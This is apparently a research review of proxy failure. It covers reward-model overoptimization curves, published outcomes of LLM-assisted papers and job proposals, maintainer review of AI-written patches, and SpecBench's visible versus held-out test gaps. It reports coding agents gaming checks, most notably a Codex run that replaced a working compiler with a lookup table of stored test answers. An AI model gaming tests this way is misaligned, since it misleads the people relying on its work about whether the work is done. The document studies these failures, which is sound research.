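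In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a measure that had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across the candidate algorithms still selected one far worse than the best. The algorithms recommended content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure underestimated this drift but was otherwise correct. Among 100,000 candidates, the best achieved 56,539 on the goal, while the one that scored highest on the measure achieved 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about practice.

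Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, because the tail of the discrepancy is unknown when the true goal is unknown. They still consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization, since the discrepancy can grow in any direction that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Their argument concerns developers who keep optimizing without a limit, so it is weaker for an agent that stops at 30 sources.

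### Measured curves

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a system optimizes against a reward model. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality and called these scores the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and recorded the gold score throughout optimization.

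They optimized in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the system writes *n* responses and the proxy picks one, as in the draft example. In reinforcement learning, training changes the system itself. To measure how far either method had moved the system from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it depends only on *n* and equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and *A* and *B* as constants fitted separately for each method, the gain in gold reward over the starting point was

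- *d*(*A* − *Bd*) for best-of-*n*, and
- *d*(*A* − *B* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *A*/2*B* and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because *d* grows very slowly with *n*, returning to zero can take many more attempts than reaching the peak. If quality peaked at 10 attempts, it would return to its starting level at about 740 attempts, according to the formula. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

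Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it on new data up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller *B*, meaning a gentler downturn. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

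Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't by itself explain the downturn, because the gold reward would still rise with the proxy, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that most of the fall comes from extremal Goodhart, in which the optimized responses become less and less like those the proxy was trained on.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as persisting across RLHF, selection among finished outputs, and direct preference optimization, a method that trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and another model served as the gold standard. The conventional reward model gave its picks the highest scores of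 the three, but the gold-standard model rated those picks lowest.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. In ten settings, with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, researchers fitted the highest gold gain as a constant plus a multiple of the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This curve flattens quickly, since the 500-fold increase in comparisons across that range raises the square root by only about 40%. The researchers also plotted gold rewards for four prompts against a normal distribution and found systematic departures, particularly in the tails. A formula that assumes normal rewards is therefore least reliable for the extreme outputs that heavy optimization selects.

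All three experiments use a model as the gold standard, and that model can share the proxy's mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out the mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can. A coding agent that reads the program checking its work is closer to having that ability. The experiments are good evidence that quality tends to rise and then fall as optimization increases, but their turning points can't be applied to an agent writing reports.

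### Reward hacking as a correlation that breaks

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines when a fall in quality counts as reward hacking by comparison with a base policy, the ordinary behavior the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves.

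In one of their test cases, a traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars help regulate a stream of human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when everyone drives roughly as people do. When the researchers optimized for speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below that of the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF.

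Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, optimizing a reward that is the exact opposite of the goal doesn't count as hacking, even though it makes things worse, because that reward was never a reasonable proxy. Optimization that produces mediocre results doesn't count either, as long as the results are no worse than the base policy's. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues called a proxy unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scale, which hardly any practical proxy is. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition lets the two rewards differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

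If the agent's first drafts are the base policy, picking the best of 10 drafts in Gans's example is not reward hacking by this definition. Quality has passed its peak, but at 0.808 it is still above the first drafts' 0.743. Picking the best of 19 is reward hacking, because quality falls below 0.743.

The charity would do better to use the agent's own reports, written without any mention of a minimum, as its base policy than to use the consultants' reports. The agent's reports separate the effect of the criterion from the agent's general ability. Measured against the consultants' reports, any weak agent would seem to be hacking, even one that had never aimed at the source count. The previous section's 40-report trial would supply the agent's reports.

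### Pass marks and maximized scores

Most of these models describe a process that keeps pushing for a higher score. The charity's contract sets a threshold instead. An agent gets no credit for a thirty-first source, so one that aims only to pass can stop at 30.

With Gans's numbers, suppose the charity accepts any report that scores at least 0.6, and the agent writes drafts until one passes, then submits it. Sound and padded drafts pass, and thin ones fail. The accepted report has an average quality of (0.49 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.4)/0.51 = 0.880, which is higher than the best-of-*n* agent achieves with any number of drafts. The number of drafts the agent can write no longer affects quality, because it doesn't keep looking for a padded draft after one passes. In Gans's model, training with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail also leads to an average quality of 0.880, because even the hardest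 training raises the probabilities of sound and padded drafts in the same proportion.

The pass mark has to be set at the right level. If it is 0.63, only the padded draft passes, so the agent writes 50 drafts on average and hands in work of quality 0.4. A pass mark at the top of a scale requires the maximum score. For example, "all tests must pass" is worded as a threshold, but it requires the highest possible share of passed tests.

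These calculations also assume that the agent starts again after a failed draft. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model similarly assumes selection from a fixed population of candidates. An agent with a checker often repairs the draft it already has, and the easiest repair may be to add what the checker found missing. Suppose the agent in Gans's example hands in any draft that meets the 0.6 pass mark, but turns a thin draft into a padded one instead of starting again. Sound reports then make up 49% of what it hands in and padded ones 51%, for an average quality of 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.51 × 0.4 = 0.645. The charity would have done better without the pass mark, since the first drafts average 0.743.

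Even an agent that always starts over can do badly under a pass mark if it rarely produces sound work. Suppose a weaker agent writes a sound report 1% of the time, a thin one 97% of the time and a padded one 2% of the time. The average quality of its first drafts is 0.599. If the charity keeps the pass mark at 0.6, two out of three reports that pass are padded, and the average quality of passing reports is 0.567.

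## Does the same criterion mean less on machine-written text than on human text?

Suppose an agent delivers ten reports on damp, each with at least 30 sources, and all ten are poor. The housing charity's director can't conclude from this that the source count has stopped tracking quality, because consultants also wrote some poor reports that met the minimum. The ten reports don't show her whether reports with more sources are still usually better.

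Decoupling means that the correlation between a criterion and quality has weakened, vanished or reversed. To show it, an investigator needs to apply the same criterion to two populations, such as human-written and machine-written reports, and to measure quality in a way that doesn't depend on the criterion. With only one population, nobody can tell whether the criterion has weakened or was always weak. If the quality measure isn't independent, the grading itself may create the correlation. For example, an expert who likes long reference lists will give higher grades to reports with more sources, whoever wrote them. A difference in average quality between the populations doesn't show decoupling. If the agent's reports were two points worse than the consultants' at every number of sources, a higher count would still indicate a better report within each group.

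Researchers have gathered roughly this kind of evidence for scientific papers and job applications. The writers were people, not autonomous agents, who used large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, to draft or polish a text, and the scientists had no written criterion to meet. The evidence therefore concerns what happens to a visible feature of writing once it becomes easy to produce. An agent that revises a report until it satisfies a contract may optimize harder for a criterion than these writers did.

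### Complex writing in scientific papers

A precisely written paper is some evidence of careful research, because describing a result exactly takes time and understanding. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this still holds when an LLM has helped with the writing. The study collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities).

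Their criterion was the complexity of the writing, for which they used the Flesch reading ease score, a standard readability formula, with its sign reversed:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835.

The score was applied to abstracts of at least 100 words. An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word scores about −34. Raising the average to 1.9 syllables per word adds about 8.5 points, roughly as much as adding eight words to every sentence. A writer can therefore raise the score a good deal just by choosing longer words.

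Kusumegi and colleagues separated LLM-assisted preprints from the rest by estimating what share of the sentences in each abstract an LLM had written or changed. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2022 and compared the vocabulary of the two versions. They then looked for the vocabulary of the rewrites in later abstracts and counted a preprint as LLM-assisted if the estimated share was above 10%.

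The measure of quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. This comparison covered 177,880 preprints from arXiv, 58,958 from bioRxiv and 31,959 from SSRN, or about one in eight of the 2.1 million.

In all three repositories, papers without signs of LLM help were more likely to be published if their abstracts were more complex. LLM-assisted papers were more complex on average, but among them, those with more complex abstracts were less likely to be published. This reversal remained after the researchers controlled for field and month of posting. It also appeared when they replaced the complexity score with syllables per word, the share of present participial clauses, or the amount of promotional language.

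Publication by a fixed date is a crude measure, partly because a preprint posted in spring 2024 had little time to get through review. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. In about 28,000 reviews, ratings from 1 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) rose with complexity for the unassisted papers and fell with it for the LLM-assisted ones.

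Both outcomes depend partly on the criterion, because reviewers read the prose of the papers they judge. Earlier research found that readers think better of papers written in clear but complex language, so part of the positive relationship among human-written papers may reflect reviewers' preference for that style. Some reviewers may also have recognized LLM prose and marked it down, which would produce a negative relationship even if the research was sound. An editor who sorts submissions by their prose would go wrong whether the negative relationship came from worse research or from reviewers marking down LLM prose.

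The negative relationship could also come from differences in how much people used the LLM. The LLM-assisted group includes abstracts in which a model tidied a few sentences and abstracts that it wrote entirely. Since LLM-assisted abstracts are more complex on average, a high complexity score within this group may partly indicate that the model wrote more of the text. If authors with weaker papers left more of the writing to the model, papers with more complex abstracts would be rejected more often, even if the complexity itself did no harm.

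Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause. Authors chose whether to use an LLM, and those who did may have differed from the others in ways that affect publication. The detector works only on abstracts, can't identify which co-author used the LLM, and probably misses text that authors edited heavily. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, on a sample of arXiv papers, but only 0.15 to 0.30 with those of another method. Random misclassification would make the two groups look more alike, so it would be more likely to hide a reversal than to create one, but errors that depend on writing style could create one.

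The data also end in June 2024, before the arrival of advanced reasoning models and of research tools that search and read many sources. Kusumegi and colleagues say later systems could amplify, alter or even reverse the effects.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is an online marketplace for short jobs such as building a website. Applicants submit a price and a short written proposal, and employers often choose among dozens of applicants. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the platform gave paying members a tool that writes a proposal for a particular job with one click. Employers can't see who has used it.

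*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Its criterion was how closely a proposal was tailored to the job. An LLM answered nine questions about each proposal it scored, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the details of the job post, and Galdin and Silbert combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18. The five questions about tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no credit for them if it was almost a copy of another by the same worker. On a small sample, the LLM's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

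They then estimated how much an applicant with a better proposal could raise the price without losing the advantage. The table compares proposals from before ChatGPT's release with those submitted after 26 March 2024. The dollar values per point are calculated from their estimates by division.

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Value to employers of a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
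| Value to employers of one extra point | $9.21 | $3.30 |
| Extra chance of a five-star completion per point, among hired workers | 1.7 percentage points | none |

The value of one extra point fell by 64%, but the value of one standard deviation fell by only 42%, because the scores were more spread out in 2024. Employers gave less weight to the differences between proposals even though those differences had grown.

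The dollar values describe what employers believed, and only the last row concerns quality. It is the nearest thing in this research to an independent measure, since employers rate the finished job and not the proposal. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose proposal scored three points higher, about one standard deviation, was about 5 percentage points more likely to complete the job with five stars. In 2024 the estimate for the same difference was zero, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The 2024 sample was smaller (1,659 hired workers against 8,185), but that margin is too narrow for sample size to explain the change. The ratings leave out everyone whom employers turned down. An employer who hires someone with a weak proposal may have another reason to trust them, which would make proposals look less informative than they are.

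Galdin and Silbert also measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on a job post and the submission of the proposal. Although the average before ChatGPT was only a minute and a half, workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with five stars. Time was still a good predictor of five-star work in 2024, but among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer scored lower on tailoring. In their regressions, a tool-written proposal scored 11.2 on average if submitted after one minute and 9.8 if submitted after four. Before ChatGPT, the scores were 5.5 and 6.7.

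Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to estimate a model of the market in which abler workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They then simulated the market without proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without proposals, employers lose their best guide to ability, because reputation and the other things they can see account for only about 3% of its variation. Workers then compete on price, and abler workers tend to have higher costs. Real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the simulation describes an extreme that the market had not reached. The model also infers each worker's ability from bids and effort, since nobody observed it directly.

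In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the launch of the same tool over a shorter period, January to September 2023, using 5.8 million applications for jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a web programming language. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a proposal matched those in the job post, giving more weight to words that were rare elsewhere. Their main outcome was the callback, in which an employer starts a private conversation with an applicant.

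Before the launch, about 7% of applications led to a callback, and a proposal one standard deviation more tailored had a callback rate about half a percentage point higher. After the launch, that advantage fell by 52%, to about a quarter of a point, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Even before the launch, tailoring predicted callbacks only weakly, accounting for less than 0.03% of the variation that other variables left unexplained. After it, employers gave 22% more weight to workers' reputation scores in callback decisions. Employers who had hired someone for similar work shortly before the launch cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and other employers cut it by a little over a quarter.

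Workers used the tool for only about 17% of applications after the launch, but tailoring also lost value in applications written without it. Its callback advantage dropped by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the others. If only the tool's proposals had lost value, the overall fall would have been roughly 12%, so most of the 52% fall must have come from employers discounting everybody's proposals, or from workers who used ChatGPT or something similar elsewhere. A worker who still wrote careful proposals by hand probably lost part of the benefit because of what other applicants were doing.

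However, callbacks and offers are decisions by employers, so they don't show whether tailoring had stopped indicating good work. Cui and colleagues also found no change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work. They think employers may have made up for the loss by relying more on work histories. Both teams studied the same platform and tool, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

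### A different result from cover letters

*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports a partly different result. In spring 2024, 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT 3.5, then the most advanced free version. Two recruiters from the firm graded each application without knowing that there were two groups.

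The recruiters in the Dutch experiment graded the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, but they were no more likely to invite the ChatGPT users to an interview. The weaker applicants' grades rose most. Cui and colleagues had found the same pattern on Freelancer.com, where an AI tool helped workers most if they had previously written generic proposals.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to recruiters caring mainly about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. ChatGPT improved standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion but did not significantly improve the passages about motivation, although students asked for help with them several times. It also reduced grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, and recruiters found the letters no clearer overall.

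The overall grade became easier to raise, but the recruiters' decisions depended on a convincing account of the applicant's motivation, which ChatGPT 3.5 couldn't write. On Freelancer.com, employers had relied on tailoring, which the platform's tool could produce. Both results fit the idea that a feature loses its value when an LLM can produce it easily. If so, the Dutch result may not last, because a better model, or one that knows more about the applicant, might write a convincing account. The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a modest effect on interviews, and nobody observed how well the applicants would have done the job.

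In a second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Some knew which letters an LLM had helped to write, and others knew only that it had helped with some. The first group didn't grade the LLM-assisted letters differently on average, but when no LLM had helped, they rated strong letters more highly and were more likely to invite the writer. AEA RCT Registry's *Cover Letter Evaluations and LLMs* describes this as an online lab experiment with recruiters from Prolific, which supplies paid research participants, so the recruiters were probably not choosing people they would work with.

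The recruiters were no better than chance at telling which letters an LLM had helped to write. If conference reviewers were equally poor at it, dislike of LLM prose would be less likely to explain the reversal in scientific papers. Employers on Freelancer.com may have been better at it, since they discounted the tool's proposals more heavily than other proposals.

### Is this extremal Goodhart?

LLM-written proposals on Freelancer.com stayed within the range of tailoring and complexity found in people's own writing, so they aren't a case of extremal Goodhart in the narrow sense. Proposals written with the platform's tool averaged 11.9 on Galdin and Silbert's scale, and many scored between 12 and 18. People had written proposals with such scores before ChatGPT, and employers had hired the highest-scoring applicants nearly four times as often as the average one. In 2024, employers hired applicants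 at about the same rate whatever their score. Cui and colleagues sorted applications into ten bands of tailoring, based on the proposals that workers had written before the launch. After the launch, a more tailored proposal gave less of an advantage in every band. Even a criterion tested on the full range of human proposals would therefore have been misleading when applied to the new ones.

The preprints are a less clear case. LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average, and Kusumegi and colleagues fitted a single trend to each group. Such a trend can't show whether complexity was associated with rejection at every level or only at high levels that human authors seldom reached. They plot both groups on the same scale, from −75 to 25, and describe the contrast as running across the distribution, which makes an association at every level more likely. Comparing assisted and unassisted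 papers of equal complexity would settle the question.

A change in how people produce text explains the Freelancer.com results better. In the first section's model, the writer's skill and effort, *s*, contribute to both quality, *Q*, and the visible feature, *F* = *s* + *v*. If a tool supplies the feature, the writer's skill and effort no longer affect it, and *F* = *t* + *v*, where *t* is the same for everyone. The correlation between *F* and *Q* is then zero, which fits the five-star completions of 2024.

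This model doesn't produce the reversal in the preprints, which requires the feature to go down as skill and effort go up. That could happen, for example, if less skilled or more hurried authors leave more of the writing to an LLM that writes more complex prose than they do, so that *F* = *t* − *s* + *v*. With the first section's variances, the correlation between *F* and *Q* would then change from 0.67 to −0.67. Nobody has measured whether scientists behave this way.

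Workers on Freelancer.com did something similar, however, submitting more than three quarters of the tool's proposals within a minute of generating them. Workers who had written more tailored proposals before the launch spent longer editing the tool's drafts, and the same worker was more likely to get an offer after editing for longer. But in Galdin and Silbert's data, tool-written proposals that took longer scored lower. The most careful users may therefore have improved their applications while moving them away from the generic draft that scores best. These are correlations from separate samples, and workers may have spent longer on the jobs that suited them best.

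This makes the failure mainly a causal one, in which the tool raises the feature without the work that used to produce it. It is extremal only in the broader sense that includes unfamiliar combinations, such as a closely tailored proposal that took its writer 30 seconds. Employers could fix a failure that was extremal in the narrow sense by ignoring any proposal that scored higher than people's proposals used to, but on Freelancer.com this would have removed hardly any of the misleading proposals. The time a worker had spent still predicted good work, but employers could not see it.

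## Does code that passes its tests still deserve to be accepted?

Passing tests should be a more reliable criterion than a tailored proposal or a complex abstract. A test runs the code and compares the result with what the customer asked for, so an agent can't pass by writing in the right style. But tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. A person who changed a program usually had to read the surrounding code, and so tended to pick up its conventions and notice what else the change might break. It therefore mattered less that the tests didn't check whether the change followed those conventions or broke something else.

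### What maintainers do with passing code

In open-source projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, either merges it into the program or asks for corrections. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from such projects, uses tests instead of a maintainer. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the agent gets a description of the problem and the code as it was before the problem was fixed, and writes a patch. A grader then runs two sets of tests, one to check the fix and one to check that existing features still work.

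In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four active maintainers review 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of these problems. The grader had passed 265 of them. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all widely used Python projects. The agents ran on five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged. METR told the maintainers that some patches came from people but not which ones.

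The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although they rated those patches on average about 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR treats the 68% as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

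These two gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the agents' patches passed the grader and the maintainers accepted about 23%. So the maintainers accepted roughly 39% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing 39 by 68 to allow for inconsistent judgement gives 57%, so a maintainer would still reject about four in ten passing AI patches. METR's summary rounds this to half.

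The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't account for the uncertainty in it. The true rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would remain, at about 16 to 30 points.

METR asked the maintainers for the main reason they rejected each patch. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. The reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would have failed the tests under earlier models now passed and fell short only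 on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved code quality.

The agents never saw the tests that graded them, so they could not have fitted their patches to those tests. The gap comes from what the tests leave out. METR's comparison does not demonstrate decoupling, however, because it includes no first drafts by human contributors. Its human patches had already been through review, often after several rounds of comments, so they represent work that maintainers once accepted, not all human work that passes the tests. First drafts might do worse than 68%.

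METR's main caveat is that each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor reads the maintainer's comments and revises. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards. Some conditions favoured the agents, since the maintainers ignored missing tests in the patches and METR deleted leftover debugging files before review. Other conditions were unrealistic, since the maintainers worked without their projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized old human patches.

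The gap was 43 points for pytest, 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn. Pytest and Sphinx each had only one maintainer reviewing patches, so their gaps may reflect the reviewer's strictness as much as the project's standards.

METR also tested whether the gap between the two measures was growing. The grader's pass rate rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' adjusted rate, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant only at the 10% level. For the models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the grader's. METR calls this weak evidence of a growing gap, and the models are now more than a year old.

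### Tests that reject good work

METR counted every patch that failed the grader as one that a maintainer would reject. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the grader had rejected a valid fix. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI later concluded that the benchmark had basic design faults, that benchmark material had ended up in training data, and that the benchmark no longer gave a useful signal.

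OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. In July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. In one review, AI agents with access to each project investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the second found 249 (34.1%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The count leaves out any faults the filter missed, because OpenAI reviewed only the flagged tasks in depth.

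Overly strict tests require implementation details that the instructions never mention, so they fail code that works. Vague or misleading instructions have much the same effect. Low-coverage tests, by contrast, check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work passes. Low coverage was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Most of the broken tasks therefore make agents look worse than they are, which is the opposite of METR's finding.

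However, broken tasks do not make a high score more trustworthy. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The top model therefore fails only 19.7% of the tasks, so if about 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete work that weak tests accepted. In others, the model may have guessed a detail it was never given, or remembered it from training. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

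OpenAI attributes the problem to how the tests were written. People wrote them for pull requests in which contributors and maintainers discussed the problem at length, and the tests only had to confirm one particular change that everyone involved understood. They were good enough for that purpose, but an agent knows only the written description, not the discussion, so the same tests can be both too strict and too lenient for its work.

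### Visible tests and held-out tests

A customer who delegates a program usually gives the agent the tests, and the agent revises the program until it passes them. Suppose the housing charity commissions a program in which tenants report damp and staff arrange repairs. One test files a report, another sorts the reports by date, and a third filters them by building. The agent could write a program that passes all three tests but crashes when somebody filters by building and then sorts the results.

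Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested agents on 30 programming tasks of this kind. The tasks range from a parser for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference solution, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task comes with a written specification, visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time, and held-out tests that combine the features. The specification tells the agent that people will use the features together. A reference solution passes every test, so the held-out tests are achievable. The gap is

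gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed.

Zhao and colleagues ran roughly 2,000 experiments with three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that they paired with several cheaper models. Nearly all the experiments ended close to 100% on the visible tests, so the visible score barely distinguished them. Claude Code's average gap was still 43 to 48 points, depending on how Zhao and colleagues organized its repeated attempts.

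The gap grew with the size of the program. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 28 points without naming a measure, so a reader could take it for the average. Zhao and colleagues report that the average gap also grows but give no rate. At 27 points per tenfold increase, the worst runs on the operating system kernel would have a gap about 50 points larger than the worst runs on the parser. The largest gap on any task under 10,000 lines was 21 points, and on tasks over 25,000 lines it reached 100. Length predicts the gap only loosely, though (*R*² = 0.21), and some short tasks had features that were hard to combine.

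Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest had one. Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and found that held-out scores rose with the ranking while visible scores barely differed. MMLU is a rough measure of programming ability, but one would expect this result if weaker models can satisfy separate checks without being able to design a program whose parts work together.

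The agents worked in a loop, with a search procedure choosing which version of the program to improve next. AIDE branches out from the version with the best visible score. Linear refines a single version step by step, and Autoresearch does the same but keeps the best-scoring version so far. None was reliably better than the others. With Codex, AIDE had the highest held-out score and Autoresearch had the largest gap, but with OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

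More search did not reliably close the gap either. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and clearly increased in later steps. Among the worst tenth of runs, it stayed large and often grew. A growing gap can be harmless early in a run, because both scores may be rising, the visible one faster. Once the visible score is close to 100%, it has little room to rise, so any substantial further growth in the gap has to come from a fall in the held-out score. That would be the downturn that Gao and colleagues measured in language models optimized against a reward model.

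An earlier study by the same team, reprinted with the paper, found a steeper trend over 100 steps. In one part, agents had to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each program ran alone, and the researchers then measured whether it sped up the training of a whole AI model. In 73.8% of cases, the program ran faster alone but did not speed up the training. The gap between the share of tasks with an apparent gain and the share with a real one widened from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Zhao and colleagues count all such cases as reward hacking, but a faster component can also fail to speed up the whole for innocent reasons, for instance because it was never the bottleneck.

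They also tried having the agent stop at intervals to ask itself whether it was exploiting the benchmark. On the processor tasks, the two best versions of this method cut the share of cases with only an apparent gain from 78.5% to about 60%, but two other versions didn't help. On a second set of tasks, in which agents improved algorithms for problems such as scheduling, one of the versions that had helped raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

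### Gaming or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues define any positive gap between the visible and held-out pass rates as reward hacking, because a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. Their own cases suggest that these gaps vary more than the definition implies. In the most blatant exploit, Codex was asked to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each program in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

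Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE discarded it because the table scored higher on the only measure AIDE used. A person would have needed only a glance at the code to choose the compiler over the table.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. In most failures, the agent had built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. It could combine two tables and group results, but when a query did both, the grouping code didn't recognize columns from the second table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. A hurried human programmer with the same tests might have made the same mistake.

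Some gap is also likely when the programmer doesn't aim at the tests. As a made-up example, suppose a programmer never looks at the tests, each feature works in 95% of the situations that tests put it in, and failures are independent. A test of one feature passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs four features passes only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, a gap of 14 points. The genuine compiler scored 53% and 43%, a gap of 10 points.

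A program that fails every test also has no gap, because it scores equally badly on the visible and held-out sets. Zhao and colleagues mention programs on the compiler task that had no gap but did not work. The held-out score is therefore a better guide to whether to accept a program, and the gap is useful mainly for judging how misleading the visible score is.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues separates a lack of information from a lack of ability. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. On a database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could do the work once the visible tests required it. But that task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the compiler task, which has 299, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly moved. On those tasks the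 agents probably could not make the features work together, even when the visible tests required it.

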